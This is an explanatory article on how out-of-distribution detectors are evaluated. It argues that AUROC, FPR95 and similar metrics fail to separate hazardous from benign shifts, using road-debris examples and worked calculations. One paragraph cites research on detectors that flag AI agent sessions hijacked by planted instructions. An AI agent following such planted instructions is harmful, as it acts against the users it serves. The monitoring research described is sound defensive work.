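# Measuring whether out-of-distribution detectors separate hazardous shifts from benign ones

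## What out-of-distribution detectors do and how they are tested

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector runs alongside a machine-learning model and flags inputs unlike the model's training data. Developers add one because a classifier must assign every input to a class it knows, and its confidence is a poor guide to whether that class makes sense. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a handwritten-digit classifier, which gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

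An automated car whose object recogniser was trained on cars, pedestrians and cyclists might meet a plastic bag drifting across the lane and then a ladder that has fallen off a truck. Neither object appeared in training, so a detector that works as designed flags both, but the car needs to brake only for the ladder. *The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2025) estimates that debris played a part in about 53,000 police-reported crashes and 72 deaths a year in the United States from 2018 through 2023, and its sample of crash reports includes ladders. Evasive action for every unfamiliar object is not a safe default, however, because nearly half of those deaths came in crashes that followed an attempt to avoid something in the road, usually by swerving. These figures come from human drivers, but an automated car that swerved for bags would run a similar risk.

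### In-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the training data. In practice, ID inputs usually come from the test split, the part of a dataset that developers hold back from training. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from some other distribution. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that runs 40 detection methods through the same tests, formally defines a distribution as OOD if practically all of its probability lies where the reference distribution has practically none. Photographs of cars meet that condition for a dataset of labelled animals.

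A semantic shift introduces classes that were absent from the training data, as the bag and the ladder do. A covariate shift changes how inputs look, or how often they occur, but not their correct labels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Contrast and brightness change, but the correct label for a pedestrian stays the same. In a covariate shift, the input density p(x) changes while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, does not.

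Papers differ on whether a covariate shift makes an input OOD. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution because its correct label is still "dog". *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) counts both kinds of shift as OOD and adds that the risks differ even between shifts of the same kind.

OOD test data are also divided into near-OOD data, which closely resemble the training data, and far-OOD data, which hardly resemble them. Detectors generally do worse on near-OOD data. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues count pictures of bottles and apples as near and handwritten digits as far. ImageNet's thousand classes were too varied to sort this way, so they grouped its OOD datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them. Near-OOD data for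 ImageNet are therefore harder for detectors by construction.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) replaces such judgements with distances between datasets, computed from the features of CLIP, a model trained on images and text together. By this measure, SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, is a moderate distance from CIFAR but far from Tiny ImageNet. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) extends the near and far labels to covariate shift, based on how much the input statistics change. None of these groupings takes danger into account.

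Safety engineers also define an operational design domain (ODD), the written set of conditions under which a system is supposed to work. The ODD may not match the conditions covered by the training data. In an example from Hodge and colleagues, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the ODD of a car developed for the European market. A rare sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the ODD, so the car should handle it, but the model may never have learned it.

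### From an input to an alarm

A detector computes an OOD score, a single number S(x) for the input x. In Zhang and colleagues' convention, a higher score means a more unfamiliar input. The detector then compares the score with a threshold λ and raises an alarm if S(x) ≥ λ. Lowering λ catches more unfamiliar inputs but also causes more false alarms.

Many scores need no retraining of the classifier. They work from its logits (the raw outputs, one per class), from the probabilities that the softmax function computes from those logits, or from its features, the numbers in an internal layer of the network. Four common scores are these:

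- Maximum softmax probability (MSP), the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, is the classifier's highest class probability. A low value is the sign of an OOD input, so the OOD score is MSP with a minus sign.
- Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use the energy, −log Σ exp(fᵢ(x)), where the fᵢ(x) are the logits. It is high when every logit is low.
- Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use the Mahalanobis distance from the input's features to the mean of the closest class, which allows for how widely the training features spread in each direction.
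- *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) uses the distance from the input's features, scaled to unit length, to the k-th closest training example.

The choice of score can determine whether a detector separates two images. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a CIFAR-10 classifier has an MSP of 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for a house-number image, so almost no threshold on MSP could tell them apart. Their energies are further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11. The two images differ in the overall level of their logits, which the softmax function discards.

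### The standard test

Hendrycks and Gimpel set the pattern that later work follows. They trained a classifier on one dataset, mixed its test split with data from elsewhere, and measured how well MSP told the two apart. Zhang and colleagues have since tightened the procedure. For CIFAR-10 it runs as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.
2. Take 9,000 of the 10,000 test images as the ID test data, and keep the other 1,000 for tuning.
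3. Choose other datasets as OOD test data. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet serve as near-OOD; handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes serve as far-OOD.
4. Remove OOD images that overlap with the ID classes. This step took 1,203 images out of Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 out of Places365, the collection of scenes.
5. Tune any adjustable settings of the detector on separate images, whose OOD classes do not recur in the test.
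6. Compute the OOD score of every test image, and summarise how well the scores separate the ID images from each OOD dataset.

Step 5 is a response to the older practice of tuning a detector on images from the same OOD datasets used to test it, which gives it an advantage that no deployed system would have. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, for example, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) tuned their detector on 1,000 images from each OOD dataset and tested it on the rest.

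In all these tests, the ground truth is the dataset an image came from, so flagging a picture of an apple counts as a correct detection, just as flagging a picture of a ladder would.

### AUROC and FPR95 on six scores

Two numbers usually summarise the result. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half. FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the positive cases. Six made-up scores for the driving system are enough to calculate both.

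| Input | Status | OOD score |
|---|---|---|
| Car | ID | 0.1 |
| Pedestrian | ID | 0.2 |
| Cyclist at dusk | ID | 0.6 |
| Ladder | OOD | 0.4 |
| Sofa in the lane | OOD | 0.5 |
| Plastic bag | OOD | 0.9 |

The OOD inputs are the positive cases. Pairing each of the three OOD inputs with each of the three ID inputs gives nine pairs. The ladder and the sofa each score higher than the car and the pedestrian but not the cyclist, and the bag scores higher than all three. The OOD input therefore scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. A detector that scored inputs at random would average 0.5, and a perfect one would reach 1.

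FPR95 requires catching at least 95% of the positives. With only three positives, that means catching all three, so the threshold has to drop to 0.4. At that threshold, the detector also flags the cyclist, one of the three ID inputs, which makes FPR95 33%.

Papers differ on which class counts as positive, so readers need to check before comparing figures. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, while Liang and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues treat ID inputs as positive. Hendrycks and Gimpel report results both ways and point out that AUROC is the same, because swapping the labels and negating the scores doesn't change which pairs are ranked correctly.

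FPR95 does change when ID inputs are the positives. The detector must then let all three ID inputs pass, so the threshold has to be just above the cyclist's score of 0.6. The ladder and the sofa also pass, which makes FPR95 67%. A false positive is now a missed unfamiliar input rather than a needless alarm. The ID-positive version is closer to how a developer would set a threshold in practice because it needs only ID data, whereas the OOD-positive version needs a sample of inputs that the system has not yet received.

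Liang and colleagues cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% for a CIFAR-10 classifier tested against cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures, so 4.3% of those pictures still passed as familiar. Lee and colleagues report the complement, the share of OOD images caught when 95% of ID images pass. They raised it from 45.6% to 90.9% in one test, which is equivalent to cutting FPR95 from 54.4% to 9.1%.

AUROC and FPR95 can also rank two detectors differently, because FPR95 describes a single threshold while AUROC averages over all of them. When Liu and colleagues replaced the MSP score with the energy score on a CIFAR-10 classifier and used texture images as the OOD data, FPR95 improved from 59.28% to 52.79%, but AUROC worsened from 88.50% to 85.22%.

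Nor does any of the four scores win everywhere. Zhang and colleagues measured these AUROCs, in percent, on near-OOD data in 2023:

| Score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 76.0 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 75.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 55.4 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 90.6 | 71.1 |

Nearest-neighbour distance performs best on the small dataset but worse than MSP on the large one. The OpenOOD protocol is still in use. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) follows it in testing a new detector on near-OOD and far-OOD images, and measures performance by AUROC and false-positive rate.

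### Familiarity and hazard

Whether an input is familiar and whether it is hazardous are separate matters, and together they give four cells.

| | Hazardous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | A pedestrian steps into the lane | A parked car stands well clear of the vehicle's path |
| **Unfamiliar** | A ladder lies across the lane | A plastic bag drifts across the lane |

An OOD score is meant to separate in-distribution inputs from out-of-distribution ones, but the decision to brake depends on whether an object is harmful. In *Detecting What Matters*, Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) build a driving system that classifies objects only as harmful or harmless, whether or not they belong to a class from training. One of their examples is a heavy metal object in the middle of the lane that a conventional system mistakes for trash and drives into.

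Road-vehicle engineers already have a similar grid. The safety standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) includes four scenario areas, which Ansys' *What is SOTIF* describes as combinations of known or unknown with safe or unsafe. The match is loose because "known" refers to what the engineering team has identified. A team can know about fallen ladders without having any pictures of them in the training data.

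Filling in the table's columns is hard, even for a seemingly easy case like the bag. *COOOL* (2024), a set of 200 dashcam videos in which human labellers marked potential hazards, lists plastic bags, kangaroos and smoke among those hazards. Taha and colleagues label an object harmful if enough of its base overlaps a danger zone in front of the car, whose length and direction depend on speed and steering angle. That rule ignores weight, so it would also label a bag harmful if it lay on the road directly ahead.

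A harmless object can also lead to harm if the model misidentifies it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2022) describes a system mistaking a roadside bike rack or signboard for a pedestrian, which can make the car brake hard. Someone labeling objects would call the bike rack harmless, but might not if they were labeling outcomes.

A test therefore needs a hazard label, which is a ground-truth record of whether an input or shift leads to harm under a stated definition of harm. Shifts that lead to harm are hazardous, and the rest are benign. *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) labels each simulated driving run by whether the vehicle crashes or leaves the road, and treats driving anomalies that lead to no hazard as of little interest.

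Hazard labels make it possible to test whether the OOD score separates the two unfamiliar cells, the ladders and the bags. The standard AUROC doesn't measure this, because it compares unfamiliar inputs only with familiar ones. In the made-up example, the bag scores higher than both the ladder and the sofa, so an AUROC for hazard among the unfamiliar inputs would be 0, compared with 0.78 for unfamiliarity. A similar problem occurs with real data. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an anomaly detector separated road-damage images from ordinary street scenes almost perfectly, largely because the two datasets were recorded under different conditions, but it could not tell a pothole from a shadow.

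A benchmark's builders can assign hazard labels by deciding which kinds of shift count as dangerous. Labels can also come from the model's errors or loss of accuracy, from what happens to the whole system after an alarm, or from safety analysts, human observers and written rules.

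## What AUROC measures and what it leaves out

AUROC is still the main metric reported in OOD detection. For example, *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical-imaging benchmarks, uses it as the primary metric. AUROC compares OOD inputs only with ID inputs, so it doesn't depend on whether a detector ranks ladders above or below plastic bags.

### The pairs behind the figure

Suppose that every OOD test input has a hazard label and that a share p of them is hazardous. Draw one OOD input and one ID input at random, as in the definition of AUROC. With probability p, the OOD draw is hazardous, and its chance of scoring higher is then the AUROC for hazardous against ID inputs. With probability 1 − p, the draw is benign, and its chance is the AUROC for benign against ID inputs. Adding the two cases gives an identity:

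AUROC(OOD against ID) = p × AUROC(hazardous against ID) + (1 − p) × AUROC(benign against ID)

The identity holds exactly for any detector and any test set. In the driving example, two of the three OOD inputs, the ladder and the sofa, are hazardous, so p is 2/3. The detector ranks them above the ID input in four of their six pairs, and it ranks the bag above the ID input in all three of its pairs. The identity gives 2/3 × 0.667 + 1/3 × 1 = 0.78, which matches the result of counting all nine pairs.

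The identity does not include AUROC(hazardous against benign), and its two terms generally don't determine that value. If a detector scores every OOD input above every ID input, both terms equal 1, and so does the overall AUROC. Shuffling the scores among the OOD inputs leaves all three figures at 1, but AUROC(hazardous against benign) can range from 0 to 1 depending on the shuffle.

### A worked example with normal scores

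Suppose the OOD scores of ID inputs, benign shifts and hazardous shifts each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. ID inputs have a mean score of 0. Benign shifts look very unfamiliar and have a mean of 4, while hazardous shifts look more like the training data and have a mean of 2.5. The difference between two independent scores then has a standard deviation of √2, so each AUROC is Φ(difference in means / √2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

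| Comparison | Calculation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous against ID | Φ(2.5/√2) | 0.961 |
| Benign against ID | Φ(4/√2) | 0.998 |
| OOD against ID, with p = 0.5 | Average of the two above | 0.980 |
| Hazardous against benign | Φ(−1.5/√2) | 0.144 |

Given one hazardous and one benign shift, the detector scores the hazardous one higher only 14% of the time, which is worse than chance. A benchmark would still report an AUROC of 0.98, which looks excellent. Reporting the two terms of the identity separately would hint at the problem, but 0.961 and 0.998 both look like good results.

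Swapping the two means, so that hazardous shifts average 4 and benign shifts 2.5, raises AUROC (hazardous against benign) to 0.86. Because each kind makes up half of the OOD data, the pooled OOD scores have the same distribution as before. The swap therefore doesn't change ID-against-OOD AUROC, FPR95 or any other metric that depends only on the scores and the ID or OOD labels, so distinguishing the two detectors requires hazard labels.

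Treating hazardous inputs as the positives and everything else as the negatives can still hide poor separation between hazardous and benign shifts. Suppose the negatives are 9,000 ID inputs and 990 benign shifts, so that benign shifts make up 9.9% of them. By the same reasoning as before, the pooled AUROC is 0.901 × 0.961 + 0.099 × 0.144 = 0.88, which still looks respectable. Even if the detector ranked every benign shift above every hazardous one, it would fall only to about 0.87. When benign shifts are rare, the comparison between hazardous and benign inputs should therefore be reported separately.

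A stronger detector would not necessarily close the gap. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) show that the best possible AUROC for OOD detection comes from scoring each input by the density ratio p_ood(x)/p_id(x), which measures how much more likely the input is under the OOD distribution than under the ID distribution. This ratio does not depend on how harmful a mistake would be. If bags are ten times as common as ladders in the OOD data, and both are equally rare in the ID data, the optimal score ranks bags higher, even if missing a ladder would do more harm.

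The same researchers tested whether this matters in practice using regret, which is a prediction's expected error beyond that of the best possible predictor. They ranked fourteen uncertainty methods by how well they detected OOD data and by how well they identified high-regret inputs. On CIFAR-10H, a version of the CIFAR-10 test images with about fifty human labels each, the two rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.18 for near-OOD data and 0.04 for far-OOD data. On a set of face photographs labelled by apparent age, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.47, so the mismatch varies with the data. Regret reflects the consequences of a shift more closely than unfamiliarity does, though it is not the same as hazard.

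A poor AUROC can also be misleading. In *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, detectors averaged close to chance at telling ID from OOD inputs, but declining to predict on the inputs with the highest scores usually reduced the model's error more than declining on randomly chosen inputs. The benchmark follows Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, who objected in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) that OOD tests evaluate detectors against an external "outlier" label rather than against the classifier's mistakes.

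AUROC also rises with any difference between the two samples, whatever its cause. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft, with faults that begin partway through each flight. When the researchers labelled the later part of each fault-free flight as anomalous, one detector reached an AUROC of 0.81 because its scores drifted during the flight. On flights with faults, its average AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54 once the researchers compared each score with a fault-free score from the same point in the flight.

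### From scores to alarms

AUROC compares one positive with one negative at a time, so it does not depend on how common hazards are, though the number of false alarms does. With 10 hazardous inputs added to the 9,000 ID inputs and 990 benign shifts, an operator who wants to catch 95% of the hazards must set the threshold at 2.5 − 1.645 = 0.855.

| Input | Number | Share above the threshold | Expected alarms |
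|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 9,000 | 19.6% | 1,766 |
| Benign shift | 990 | 99.9% | 989 |
| Hazardous shift | 10 | 95% | 9.5 |

The detector raises about 2,765 alarms, of which 9 or 10 flag real hazards. The swapped detector has identical standard test results but catches the same share of hazards with only about 645 alarms.

Precision is the share of alarms that are real. If π is the prevalence of hazards, TPR the share of hazards that trigger an alarm, and FPR the share of harmless inputs that do, then

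precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Here π is 0.001 and FPR is 27.6%, so precision is 0.34%, and about one alarm in 290 is real. That FPR is a weighted average of 19.6% for ID inputs and 99.9% for benign shifts, so precision changes with the mix of harmless inputs even if the share of hazards stays the same.

Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured both effects. Their detectors use the record of an AI agent's tool calls to flag sessions in which an attacker has planted instructions. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was 0.076, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. Changing only the share of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks, moved precision between 0.039 and 0.117. These detectors look for attacks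 rather than unfamiliar inputs, but the same arithmetic applies to out-of-distribution detectors.

Published tests rarely resemble such conditions. Across eleven evaluations of similar detectors, Abbasi and colleagues found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples in test sets that mixed both classes. None of the evaluations varied that share.

*Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (Rashidi, 2026) gives a cruder example from surveillance video. Rashidi built detectors from ordinary footage and tested them on the same scenes, where their AUROC averaged 0.704. At the threshold that caught 90% of anomalous frames, they raised a median of about 26,400 false alarms an hour, or seven a second. Each frame counts as a separate alarm, so a system that merged consecutive frames would raise far fewer. Rashidi also notes that even true alarms need not involve danger, because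 the labelled anomalies include bicycles on a walkway and people running.

### What FPR95 and precision-recall curves add

FPR95 uses a single threshold, so it is closer than AUROC to how a detector operates, but it still averages over hazardous and benign shifts. In the normal example with p = 0.5, a threshold of about 1.20 catches 95% of the OOD inputs and flags 11% of the ID inputs. The 95% is the average of a 99.7% detection rate for benign shifts and a 90% rate for hazardous ones, so nearly all of the missed OOD inputs are hazardous.

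The version of FPR95 with ID inputs as the positives has the same weakness. At the threshold that lets 95% of ID inputs pass, 1.645, 10% of OOD inputs also pass. The pass rate is 20% for hazardous shifts and under 1% for benign ones. With hazard labels, an evaluator can compute FPR95 on hazardous against benign shifts alone. For this detector it is 99.9%, so catching 95% of the hazardous inputs requires flagging almost every benign one.

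FPR95 may also describe a threshold that the deployed system doesn't use. In the spacecraft tests of Mittag and colleagues, the two detectors with the lowest average FPR95 were almost tied, at 0.378 and 0.384. The slightly better one, which also had the highest AUROC, raised its first alarm an average of 272 steps after the fault began, while the other took 49. Each flight continued for 334 steps after the fault began, and a detector that never raised an alarm was given a delay of 334. The slower detector used the highest score on held-out normal data as its alarm threshold, so its delay partly reflects a cautious setting.

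A precision-recall curve shows precision at each level of recall, the share of positives caught. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) credits Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) with showing that precision-based summaries depend on prevalence in a way that ROC-based summaries don't. A detector that scores at random has a precision of about 0.5 on a test with equal numbers of positives and negatives, but 0.001 when 10 of 10,000 inputs are hazards.

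If hazardous inputs are the positives, the curve shows the problem in the worked example. Precision peaks at about 0.6%, at a threshold near 2. It then falls to 0.4% at a threshold of 3, because raising the threshold removes hazards from the alarms faster than it removes benign shifts. If the 990 benign shifts were ordinary ID inputs instead, precision at a threshold of 3 would be about 19%.

OOD benchmarks, however, usually draw the curve with OOD inputs as the positives. For the same 10,000 inputs and a threshold of 2, the detector then catches 97% of the positives with a precision of 83%. Both figures correctly measure how well it detects unfamiliar inputs, but only about one in 170 of its alarms is a hazard. Some benchmarks, including *OpenMIBOOD*, also compute the area under the curve with ID inputs as the positives, which adds no information about hazards either.

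Areas under precision-recall curves are not comparable between tests with different class ratios. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), a survey of methods for network-structured data, therefore reports average precision separately for each OOD prevalence. Abbasi and colleagues instead use the precision formula to recalculate their results for attack rates from 1% to 10%. Their method assumes the scores within each class stay the same as the rate changes. A developer who doesn't know how often hazards will occur can use this method to plot results for a range of rates, but still needs to choose a realistic mix of harmless inputs.

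All these figures, including AUROC and FPR95, also leave out any object that has no score. An object-detection network scores only the objects it draws a box around. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) shows images in which a network trained on driving scenes drew no box around any of the unknown objects. The figures don't count those misses, although an object that a car's vision system overlooks entirely may be the worst case.

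### AUTC and the choice of threshold

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, criticised the standard metrics on different grounds. AUROC depends on how much the ID and OOD scores overlap but not on the size of the gap between them. A detector that gives every ID input 0.49 and every OOD input 0.51 has an AUROC of 1, as does one that gives them 0 and 1. For the first detector, a small error in setting the threshold could misclassify all the ID inputs or all the OOD inputs.

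The area under the threshold curve (AUTC) is an alternative to AUROC for scores between 0 and 1, with OOD inputs as the positives. The evaluator plots the false-positive rate and the false-negative rate against the threshold, then averages the areas under the two curves. Lower values are better, with 0 being perfect and random scoring giving 0.5.

The paper introduces the idea with two imaginary models tested on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the house-number photographs. Standard metrics favour model 2, but the researchers argue that model 1 may be preferable in practice because it separates the two sets of scores much more clearly. The reversal on this pair is an illustration rather than a measurement. They also tested two real detectors trained on CIFAR-10. One was ODIN, the detector of Liang and colleagues, and the other was SNGP, a network designed to preserve distances between inputs in its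 features. The results, in percent, were as follows:

| OOD data | AUROC, ODIN | AUROC, SNGP | AUTC, ODIN | AUTC, SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.11 | 97.38 | 33.57 | 26.42 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 97.89 | 99.09 | 35.21 | 16.13 |
| SVHN | 89.90 | 99.06 | 40.41 | 18.32 |

Of the real detectors, ODIN has the better AUROC on Tiny ImageNet, but SNGP has the better AUTC. On SVHN, SNGP is better on both metrics.

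AUTC may not rank the better detector higher on Tiny ImageNet. When Humblot-Renaux and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of ID images, ODIN missed 4.3% of the Tiny ImageNet images and SNGP missed 14.1%. A developer who planned to flag 5% of ID images would have chosen better using AUROC than AUTC.

The formula for AUTC helps explain the disagreement. For scores between 0 and 1, the area under the false-positive curve equals the mean ID score, and the area under the false-negative curve equals 1 minus the mean OOD score. AUTC is the average of these two areas, (1 + mean ID score − mean OOD score)/2. Stretching the scores can therefore change AUTC even if the detector still raises the same alarms at the corresponding thresholds. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list this sensitivity as a limitation of the metric, along with the equal weight it gives to the two kinds of error.

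AUTC, like AUROC, has no term comparing hazardous inputs with benign ones. The mean OOD score in its formula is p times the mean hazardous score plus (1 − p) times the mean benign score, so AUTC splits in the same way as AUROC. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, discusses AUTC alongside AUROC and FPR95 and says that it deliberately considers only the distinction between ID and OOD inputs.

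The critique's more useful result is that ODIN missed far more OOD images when its threshold wasn't chosen for the dataset being tested. Benchmarks often treat each OOD dataset as a separate problem and may give each its own threshold, but a deployed detector needs one threshold for all inputs. ODIN missed 18.5% of the house numbers in SVHN with a threshold chosen for that dataset to make the two error rates equal, but 50.9% with the common threshold, which flagged 5% of ID images. A threshold set from ID data alone, or from a separate set of OOD images, gives a more realistic test.

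### Error costs in ranking metrics

AUROC is appealing partly because users don't have to specify how bad each type of error is. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) argues that AUROC still implicitly weights the errors, and that it weights them differently for each classifier.

To follow the argument for an OOD detector, let c be the cost of missing an OOD input and 1 − c the cost of a false alarm, scaled so that the two add up to 1. If a share π of inputs is OOD, the expected loss at a given threshold is

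c × π × (miss rate) + (1 − c) × (1 − π) × (false-alarm rate)

For each value of c, one threshold gives the lowest loss. A developer who doesn't know c can take a weighted average of these lowest losses over its plausible values. Hand showed that this average equals 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC) if the weight on each threshold matches how often the detector's scores fall there. Ranking detectors by AUROC therefore ranks them by average loss, but with weights on c that depend on each detector's scores. Hand compares this to measuring people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the person.

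The normal example shows how much the weights can change even when the relative seriousness of the errors stays the same. With equal numbers of hazardous and ID inputs, AUROC puts about 36% of its weight on cases where neither error is more than ten times as serious as the other. For benign and ID inputs, whose scores are further apart, that share is about 7%.

Hand proposed the H measure, which uses the same weights for every classifier. By default, it gives most weight to moderate cost ratios and treats the two errors symmetrically. A researcher who knows more can choose other weights. In his example with bank customers, one classifier had an AUROC of 0.567 and an H of 0.038, while another had an AUROC of 0.591 and an H of 0.035. The two metrics rank the classifiers in opposite orders, though both classifiers are weak and the differences are small. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012) later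 revisited the default weights in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, defended AUROC. As the probability of ranking a random pair correctly, it has the same meaning for every classifier, and Hand's objection applies only when people read it as an average loss. They showed that it can be read coherently even as an average loss if the user does not always find the best threshold. Suppose the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen test input, and every balance between the two errors is equally likely, with prevalence and cost combined into one weight. The expected loss is then (1 − AUROC)/2 + 1/4, which falls as AUROC rises and uses the same weights for every classifier.

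They consider Hand's assumption of best thresholds too optimistic, because the threshold that works best on validation data may not work best on new data. The objection is fair for OOD detection, where nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar inputs will arrive. But their own assumption describes a user who is unusually careless in setting thresholds. Even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 1/4 under that assumption, all of it from badly placed thresholds.

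The defence works best for a researcher comparing scores before anyone has decided where to use them. A detector whose ROC curve lies above another's everywhere is at least as good at every cost ratio and prevalence, so the researcher can compare the two without knowing the costs. But curves often cross. Hand cites a comparison of classifiers on ten datasets, only one of which had a classifier that was best throughout. When curves cross, the detector with the higher AUROC may do worse at the thresholds an operator would use.

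Safety engineers usually know which errors are worse, even if they can't say by how much. Missing a ladder is worse than braking for a bag, so thresholds that miss few hazards matter most. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no one would choose. An evaluator can instead compare detectors only over the acceptable range of thresholds, or use the H measure with weights that favour catching hazards.

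Neither adjustment helps if the positive class is still "unfamiliar", because a missed bag then adds as much to the loss as a missed ladder. In the worked example, the original and swapped detectors have identical ROC curves for OOD against ID inputs, so they have the same expected loss for every value of c. But to catch 95% of the hazards, one raises about 2,765 alarms and the other about 645.

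## Why distant test sets are easy and close ones are hard

A detector can separate animal photographs from images of house numbers almost perfectly and still fail to separate cats from dogs. Its score therefore depends heavily on which OOD data a benchmark uses.

### Low-level cues in distant test sets

The best-known far-OOD test pairs CIFAR-10 with SVHN. CIFAR-10 images show animals and vehicles against varied backgrounds, while SVHN images are close crops of house numbers, often on a plain surface. The two sets also differ in contrast, edges and fine detail. Zhang and colleagues point out that the far-OOD sets for CIFAR-10 are easier to detect because they differ from it in these low-level statistics as well as in meaning.

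A detector can use such differences without recognising any object. The PNG format, for example, stores a plain image in fewer bytes than a detailed one, so a rule that flagged small PNG files would catch many images of house numbers. On the road, the same rule would flag an ordinary car in fog and might miss a ladder lying in front of a hedge.

Some real scores behave partly like this rule. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) plots several OOD scores against PNG file size for CIFAR-10 test images. Every score except the paper's new one varied strongly with file size, even though all the images were in-distribution. *Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that its detector worked better when the ID and OOD datasets differed more in complexity.

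Success on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, also transfers poorly. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) trained models to tell CIFAR images from SVHN images. Some did so perfectly, but the models did not reliably detect other OOD data. The paper's explanation is that the task was easy, so the models learned features specific to house numbers.

Low-level cues can also mislead a detector. *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) reports that Nalisnick and colleagues (2018) showed that deep generative models, which estimate how probable an image is, are especially bad at separating CIFAR-10 from SVHN. These models tend to give simple images, such as the house numbers in SVHN, a high probability.

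With current classifiers, detectors have almost no room to improve at separating CIFAR-10 from SVHN. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-10, and the Mahalanobis distance separated CIFAR-10 test images from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.998.

### How benchmarks came to separate near from far

Most OOD datasets in earlier papers would count as far-OOD under the criteria of Zhang and colleagues. Researchers in the related field of open-set recognition used a harder test. They split a single dataset, treating, for example, six CIFAR-10 classes as known and the other four as unknown. Because all the images came from the same source, low-level cues did little to distinguish known images from unknown ones. But such a test has few classes and doesn't resemble most real applications.

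OpenOOD v1.5 keeps some of this control at a larger scale. Each near-OOD group includes a dataset from the same source as the ID data. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for example, are both subsets of the Tiny Images collection. For ImageNet, the near-OOD set SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 categories of ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet. A second near-OOD set, NINCO, has 5,879 hand-selected images. OpenOOD v1.5 also leaves out some older test sets because obvious artefacts in their images made detection trivial.

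Near-OOD data can be easier to detect than far-OOD data when content alone defines the groups. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 80.3% for MSP on the near-OOD group and 77.8% on the far-OOD group. The energy score's AUROC was also higher on the near-OOD group, at 80.9% compared with 79.8%.

### Scores of current pretrained models

Near-OOD scores on ImageNet have risen more slowly than far-OOD ones. Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported an AUROC for MSP of 76.0% on near-OOD data and 85.2% on far-OOD data. The best combination of training method and score reached 82.2% and 96.1%, gains of 6 and 11 points. In *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026), a method that adds a second signal to existing scores reached 85.0% on near-OOD data and 91.9% on far-OOD data. The classifiers differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but near-OOD detection on ImageNet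 remains unsolved.

An average over several datasets can hide how large the difference is. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reports that ViM, a score that combines features with logits, had an AUROC of 99.3% and an FPR95 of 3.2% on iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs. On SSB-hard, its AUROC was 76.5% and its FPR95 was 73.3%.

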